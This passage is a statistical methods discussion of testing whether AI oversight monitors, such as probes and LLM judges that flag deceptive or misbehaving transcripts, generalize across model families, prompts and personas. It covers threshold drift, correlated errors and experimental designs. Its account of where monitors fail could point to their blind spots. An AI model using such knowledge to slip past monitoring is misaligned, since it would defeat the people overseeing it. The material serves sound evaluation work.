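Testers can choose a scale without noticing when they choose a statistical model. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen argues for logistic models, which work in logits, for binary outcomes such as whether a monitor flagged a transcript. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recommends a version with random effects for language-model benchmarks. These models handle random prompts and families well, but any interaction they detect is in logits. It is safest to choose the scale before seeing the results and then report whether the interaction also appears on the other scale.

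### Thresholds that fail while ranking survives

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting faked speech, proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves a related measure unchanged. A monitor can therefore keep its AUROC on a new model family and still become useless at its old threshold.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centered on 0 for benign transcripts and on 2 for misbehaving ones. The developer sets the threshold at 1.645, which flags 5% of benign transcripts. On a new family, every score shifts by the same amount.

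| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 5% | 64% |
| Up by 1 | 0.92 | 26% | 91% |
| Down by 1 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 26% |

A tester who reports only AUROC would see no transfer gap, while one who reports only recall would see a large gap in the bottom row and might retrain a probe that only needed a new threshold.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in detectors of regulatory violations. Moving their probe to a different regulatory domain barely lowered its AUROC, from 0.952 to 0.943. But with one threshold kept fixed across domains, the false-positive rate at 95% recall rose to 77–94%, so each new domain needed its own threshold. Existing guard models had the opposite problem. Qwen3Guard ranked violations well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but at its built-in threshold its F1,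 which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.158. Resetting the threshold with ten labeled pairs raised its F1 to 0.804.

*When Benchmarks Lie* found that the best threshold for misuse probes ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on which dataset the researchers held out. Using the default of 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on the email attacks and by less than one point on some other datasets.

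*Beyond AUROC* (2026) separates the two failures by keeping the detector and threshold fixed and measuring the share of new benign examples that the detector flags. If that share differs from the intended rate but AUROC has not dropped, the developer can reset the threshold using only benign examples from the new setting. Alpman and Altun did this for probes moved between models. Resetting the thresholds put every probe's false-positive rate near 5%, so the useful comparison was recall, which was 81.1% for one type of moved probe and 50.7% for another.

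Resetting the threshold won't help if the ranking has failed too. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes scored 0.996–0.999 on data like their training data but 0.701–0.860 on a set that included 70 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. With the old thresholds, the probes blocked 48 to 69 of those harmless prompts. New thresholds fitted to matched pairs still left an error of 0.229–0.329.

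### Cells that share prompts

Crossed designs reuse the same prompts in many cells, so the errors in those cells are correlated. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, for example, all four models processed the same prompts. If a dataset contains unusually hard prompts, all four scores will be lower, so four low scores are not four independent pieces of evidence.

Suppose each cell has a standard error of σ and the errors for different families have a correlation of *r*. The average over *F* families has variance

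σ²(1 + (*F* − 1)*r*) / *F*,

and the difference between two families has variance 2σ²(1 − *r*). With σ = 0.03, *r* = 0.5 and three families, the average has a standard error of 0.024, compared with 0.017 if the cells were independent. The difference has a standard error of 0.030, compared with 0.042. A tester who ignores the shared prompts will therefore be too confident about the average and not confident enough about the differences between families.

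The second effect is a good reason to reuse prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing models item by item, so that differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison.

Models can also be related. In Anand's data, open-weight judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. If monitored models follow the same pattern, testing on five sizes of Qwen gives much less evidence about new families than testing on five different families would.

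### What to report

Readers can check most of these problems if a paper gives them enough to recalculate the results. Many papers don't. Anand audited papers that used a judge to compare systems, and only 46–67% reported uncertainty of any kind. For tests of whether a monitor generalizes, a minimal standard would be:

- a table with the monitor's score in every cell, on a stated scale, with empty cells marked
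- the number of misbehaving and benign transcripts in each cell, the number of distinct prompts behind them, and how many the tester discarded and why
- the alias pattern, or which factors changed together if nobody planned the design
- which factors the claim treats as fixed and which as random
- the data used to set the threshold, and the false-positive rate that resulted in each cell
- intervals that resample families and prompt sources as well as transcripts

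To calculate such an interval, the tester randomly draws as many families as the original design had from those tested, allowing repeats. The tester then draws prompt sources the same way, followed by prompts within each source, keeping every model's responses to a prompt together. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the average gap varies. Resampling only the questions, which Anand describes as the usual careful practice, made intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow in that study because it did not account for the choice of judge.

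Resampling works poorly with very few families. For the mean probe, one in nine resamples of the three families contains the same family three times. If the tester resamples only families, the 95% interval runs from the worst result to the best, −0.348 to +0.073, which is much narrower than the −0.80 to +0.39 calculated earlier. The workflow paper advises describing results from fewer than five independent models without generalizing beyond them.

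In that case the tester can list each family's gap and recalculate the average with each family left out. *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark of implied meaning in two languages, uses this check on an interaction between a model's origin and the test language, and the interaction stayed positive whichever model was left out. For the monitors, the mean probe's average loss is 0.34 without Nemotron, 0.14 without Qwen and 0.13 without Gemma, while the judge's average loss stays between 0.39 and 0.43.

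## What separation costs and how to choose a design

Separating the factors costs money in three places. Each model family has a fixed cost for hosting the model, storing its activations, training probes and sometimes fine-tuning. Each cell has a cost for writing prompts and checking that they produce the intended behavior. Each transcript has a cost for generation and labeling. With *F* families, *C* cells and *T* transcripts, and illustrative prices of 200, 10 and 0.2,

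cost = 200*F* + 10*C* + 0.2*T*.

The table applies these figures to designs with four factors. The last column gives the standard error of the difference in AUROC between two levels of a factor, assuming equal numbers of misbehaving and benign transcripts and the noise of a monitor that performs near chance.

| Design | Families | Cells | Transcripts per cell | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
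| One factor at a time | 2 | 5 | 200 | 650 | 0.058 |
| Half fraction | 2 | 8 | 200 | 800 | 0.029 |
| Full factorial | 2 | 16 | 200 | 1,200 | 0.020 |
| Full factorial, smaller cells | 2 | 16 | 100 | 880 | 0.029 |
| Nine cells, three levels | 3 | 9 | 200 | 1,050 | 0.033 |
| All cells, three levels | 3 | 81 | 200 | 4,650 | 0.011 |

With 200 transcripts per cell, the half fraction costs 400 less than the full factorial, mostly because it uses half as many transcripts. If both designs use 1,600 transcripts, the full factorial costs only 80 more and measures main effects just as precisely. It also lets the tester estimate all 15 effects separately.

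A fractional design therefore reduces setup but not the number of transcripts. This can matter if cells are expensive to set up. If each cell needed its own simulated workplace for a software agent, at a cost of 100, the half fraction would cost 1,520 and the full factorial with smaller cells would cost 2,320.

The half fraction may save less work than it appears to, even on setup. It includes all eight combinations of prompt source, domain and persona, and runs each on one of the two model families. The full factorial runs each on both. A tester who can reuse prompts across families therefore writes the same number for either design, and the only extra setup work in the full factorial is checking how the other model responds to them.

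Smaller cells limit what the tester can measure within each one. If a cell has 50 benign transcripts, a 1% false-positive rate is half a transcript, so the tester would have to combine benign transcripts from several cells to set a threshold at that rate.

The prices also depend on the monitor. A judge needs no activations, so adding a family may cost little more than access to the model. If each family costs 10 for a judge and 200 for a probe, a design with eight families, eight prompt combinations per family and 25 transcripts per cell would cost 1,040 for the judge and 2,560 for the probe.

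### Why larger cells don't make a fraction more precise

When the total number of transcripts is fixed, a fractional design is no more precise than the full design, even though its cells are larger. Chen (2026) explains why in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*. In a half fraction, each cell has twice as many transcripts, which halves the variance of its score. But each score also gets twice the weight in the estimate, which multiplies its contribution to the variance by four. Each cell therefore contributes twice as much variance, and with half as many cells, the total variance is the same.

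Chen's result covers averages, such as the share of transcripts a monitor flags, over units that the experimenter randomly assigns to cells. It should hold approximately for AUROC, whose variance is also roughly inversely proportional to the number of transcripts.

A fractional design can have a lower true variance than the full design if the aliased effects differ between units. In one of Chen's simulations, the variance was 4.0 for each half fraction and 8.0 for the full design, in scaled units. But the usual formula gave an average estimate of about 9 for every design, so an experimenter would report much the same confidence interval with a half fraction as with the full design.

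The full design also allows a test of the assumption behind the fraction. Its 16 cells divide into two half fractions. One estimates the family effect plus the interaction of the other three factors, and the other estimates the family effect minus that interaction. If the interaction is zero, the two estimates should agree apart from noise. For two halves, Chen's test statistic is

*T* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)² / (*u*₁ + *u*₂),

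where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two estimates and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their estimated variances. A value above 3.84 is evidence against the assumption at the 5% level. A tester who runs only one half has nothing to compare it with.

The test can easily miss a real problem. With 100 transcripts in each of the 16 cells, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.058. The probe described earlier loses 0.25 only when pressured prompts, finance and the broker persona occur together. Its two estimates differ by 0.125, so the test misses the interaction about four times in ten. Chen warns that passing the test doesn't establish the assumption. Using the result to choose how to calculate the effect can also produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often.

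### Few families, many prompts

The standard errors in the cost table are calculated as if the noise were independent across cells. But testers usually set up one model, run all the prompts on it, and then move on to the next. Anything peculiar to a model's setup, such as an unlucky training sample for the probe or a poor choice of layer, therefore affects every cell for that model.

Statisticians call this a split-plot design. *Split-Plot Designs* (Jones and Nachtsheim, 2009) illustrates it with a farm trial in which each field can have only one irrigation method but its parts can have different fertilizers. The field is a whole plot and its parts are subplots. In a monitor test, the model is the whole plot and the cells run on it are the subplots.

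The reason for the arrangement is cost. Setting up the model afresh for each of 16 cells with 100 transcripts would cost 3,680 instead of 880. The drawback is a larger error for the effect of family. Let σ²_W be the variance between setups and σ² the variance of a cell's score within a setup. With two models and eight cells on each, the variances are

family effect: 2(σ²_W + σ²/8)

prompt effect: σ²/4.

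Setup variance cancels out of the prompt effect because each model runs both kinds of prompt. If σ_W is 0.05 and σ is 0.058, the standard error is 0.076 for the family effect and 0.029 for the prompt effect. Setup variance also cancels out of interactions between family and prompts. A tester can therefore measure how much a prompt effect differs between two models more precisely than the average difference between the models.

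Collecting more transcripts barely improves the estimate for family. Doubling them raises the cost to 1,200 and lowers the standard error from 0.076 to 0.074. Adding another model from each family while keeping the total at 1,600 transcripts costs 1,440 and lowers the standard error to 0.058, if models within a family vary by the same σ_W. The extra models also make it possible to estimate σ_W, which can't be done with one setup per family.

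Ignoring the two kinds of error can reverse a conclusion. Jones and Nachtsheim reproduce an experiment that tested the corrosion resistance of steel bars at three furnace temperatures with four coatings. The experimenters heated the furnace six times, twice to each temperature, with four bars each time. Results varied widely between batches at the same temperature: the two at 370°C averaged 82 and 138. Treating all 24 bars as independent made the effect of temperature significant (*p* = 0.003) but not that of coating (*p* = 0.386). The split-plot analysis gave the opposite result, with *p* = 0.209 for temperature and 0.002 for coating. A tester who made this mistake could misreport a difference between two setups as a difference between model families, and miss a real effect of the prompts.

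Reusing prompts across models adds another shared error. NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?*, a page in an engineering handbook, describes a similar case in chip manufacturing, where wafers go through one process in batches and then through a second process in different batches. This strip-plot design has separate errors for the batches in each process and for the individual wafer. In a monitor test, the corresponding errors come from the model's setup, the particular prompts and the individual cell. If the finance prompts happen to be unusually hard, running them on more models won't correct the estimate for finance.

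### Running half the cells, then the rest

A tester who is unsure whether all 16 cells are necessary can start with half of them. Suppose the half fraction described earlier gives an AUROC of 0.70 in the two cells where the broker answers finance questions and 0.90 in the other six. The estimated effects of finance and the broker are −0.10 each. The combined estimate for the family × prompt source and domain × persona interactions is also −0.10, and the tester can't tell from the eight scores which interaction is responsible.

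To separate them, the tester runs a follow-up fraction with the persona reversed, so that each default cell becomes a broker cell and each broker cell becomes a default cell. The same comparison now estimates family × prompt source *minus* domain × persona. If the real problem is the broker answering finance questions, the result is +0.10, and combining the two fractions gives

family × prompt source = (−0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0

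domain × persona = (−0.10 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.10.

If family × prompt source were responsible, the follow-up estimate would be −0.10 again.

The follow-up costs 400 if both models are still running and 800 if the tester has to set them up again. In the first case, the total is 1,200, the same as running all 16 cells from the start. A tester who finds nothing ambiguous in the original eight cells can skip the follow-up and save 400 compared with running all 16.

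The four cells in the finance half of the follow-up fraction may be enough to tell which interaction is present, and running them adds 200 to the total. If broker and finance interact, the two broker cells score 0.70 and the two default cells score 0.90. If family and prompt source interact, all four score 0.80. This shortcut assumes no interactions among three or more factors.

Reversing the signs of all four factors here would reproduce the same eight cells, because changing four signs leaves their product unchanged. Reversing every factor did work in Box and Hunter's filtration example.

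Chen's results for the full design also apply to two halves planned in advance, provided the outcomes don't depend on when the experimenter runs each half. For example, a provider might update a judge between the halves. If the update shifts every score in the second half by the same amount, the shift cancels out of the main effects and two-factor interactions. A change that affects only Qwen would instead appear partly as an effect of family and partly as an interaction among the other three factors. Repeating one or two of the original cells on each model would help reveal such changes.

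### When some cells are unavailable

Standard fractional designs require particular cells, some of which may be unusable. For instance, Qwen often failed to adopt deceptive personas in *The Geometry of Lies*. If Qwen fails to adopt the broker persona, the half fraction loses two of its eight cells.

A D-optimal design chooses the best set from the cells that remain. The tester first decides which effects to estimate, then builds a matrix *X* with a row for each cell and a column for each coefficient. A computer searches for the rows that maximize

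det(*X*ᵀ*X*).

A larger determinant means less joint uncertainty about the coefficients.

For a statistical model with only an average and four main effects, the complete half fraction has a determinant of 32,768. The six usable cells have a determinant of 4,096, and adding the best two cells raises it to 16,384. One such pair keeps Qwen and the prompts and domains from the two lost cells but uses the default persona. Another keeps the broker persona and switches to Llama.

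With the Qwen pair, the standard error rises from 0.029 to 0.035 for family and to 0.041 for persona. All the evidence about the broker now comes from Llama, and no choice of cells can show whether Qwen would respond differently.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used a D-optimal design to study systems that look up documents before answering a question. Eight design choices with two to five options each gave 30,720 possible configurations, and they estimated that testing them all would cost about $600,000 in language-model calls. They planned to test 242, slightly more than the 232 coefficients in a statistical model with every main effect and two-factor interaction.

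Levy and colleagues ran 167 configurations. They dropped 63 that used GraphRAG, which adds a graph of people, places and other entities to the document index, and another 12 timed out. The timeouts did little harm to the estimates of main effects, since the remaining design was 99.3% as efficient as the planned one without GraphRAG. Interactions are a bigger problem because removing GraphRAG still leaves 212 coefficients, and 167 average scores can't determine all of them. One appendix describes the interactions between all 28 pairs of design choices as estimable, but elsewhere Levy and colleagues accept that the design can't estimate them jointly. They could examine each pair separately, but the estimates may include parts of other effects.

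The reason for dropping GraphRAG is also questionable. A small isolated test showed no improvement in retrieval quality, but it didn't measure whether answers were faithful to the documents. The main study then found that isolated tests poorly predicted retrieval quality in complete systems. Based on their separate gains, three techniques should have improved retrieval quality by 47%, but together they improved it by 17%.

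The study also resembles a split-plot experiment, because the 167 configurations shared 48 ways of preparing the document index. Any random variation in preparing an index would affect every configuration that used it. Index preparation includes the two choices most strongly associated with retrieval quality, so those results may be less certain than they would be with 167 independent configurations.

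### Broad test sets or crossed grids

A crossed grid covers only conditions the tester thought to include, and it grows with every added factor. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* argues that this growth makes complex factorial designs impractical for many ecological problems. For a monitor, the alternative is a broad test set of transcripts from many sources, with no attempt to balance their properties.

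A broad set is better for finding failures the tester didn't expect. If a monitor fails on a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of a population, a random sample of 200 prompts from that population has an 87% chance of including at least one. A grid built without that kind of prompt will miss the failure, however many transcripts the tester adds. More prompt sources also make the average score more reliable.

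A broad set can also be closer to deployment, where conditions that a grid holds fixed may change the result. In the retrieval study, one configuration did best with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but another beat it from 25,000 onward and scored 13.7% higher at 200,000. A factorial experiment using only the small collection would have favored the configuration that did worse on larger ones.

But variety doesn't make a test set representative. Public datasets contain what researchers chose to collect, and their relative sizes rarely match how often each situation occurs in use. The label may also correlate with the source, as it did in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

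The grid is clearly better for explaining a failure, while the broad set is usually better for discovering one. The two can share their largest expense. At the illustrative prices, a grid of 16 cells with 100 transcripts each and a broad set of 1,600 transcripts would together cost 1,200 on the same two models, not counting the work of collecting the broad set. The grid alone would cost the same with 200 transcripts per cell. The tester can also add variety by using many different prompts in each grid cell.

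### Choosing by the question

*Does the monitor fail?* A broad set, scored separately for each source, is the best place to start. If the tester has only one new setting in mind, comparing two cells that differ in every factor requires 500 and would detect a fall of 0.16 in AUROC about four times in five. Offsetting changes could keep the score stable in one such comparison, so the tester should try several combinations before concluding that the monitor generalizes.

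*Why does it fail?* The tester can work through these steps:

1. If AUROC has held up, try resetting the threshold before building a grid.
2. Choose factors that can change separately, and include both the familiar cell and the failing cell in the design.
3. If the aim is only to find a quick repair, start from the failing cell and undo one change at a time. With four factors this takes five cells and costs 650. It shows whether any single repair would help, but it can miss a repair that requires two changes together.
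4. To explain the failure with up to four two-level factors, run all the combinations and reduce the number of transcripts per cell if necessary. With five factors, or with expensive cells, start with a fraction that keeps two-factor interactions separate from one another.
5. If some cells are unavailable, list the interactions that matter before using a D-optimal search. Count the coefficients again if any planned runs fail.
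6. Use follow-up cells to separate the largest effects that remain merged, and analyze the family effect with its own error term.

*How well will it work in use?* The tester should sample from the traffic the monitor will read, using the deployed model and threshold. Additional families are needed only if the claim covers them. With 10,000 ordinary transcripts, a tester can measure a 1% false-positive rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. If misbehavior is rare, only the 100 or so transcripts the monitor flags need labels.

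The same sample will usually contain too little misbehavior to measure recall, so the tester has to add examples from many prompt sources and weight them by how often each situation is likely to occur. A crossed grid usually gives every cell equal weight, which can be misleading. The monitor described earlier catches 90% of trivia lies and 60% of finance lies, an average of 75% with equal weights. If a tenth of the lies it meets in actual use concern finance and the rest trivia, it would catch 87%.
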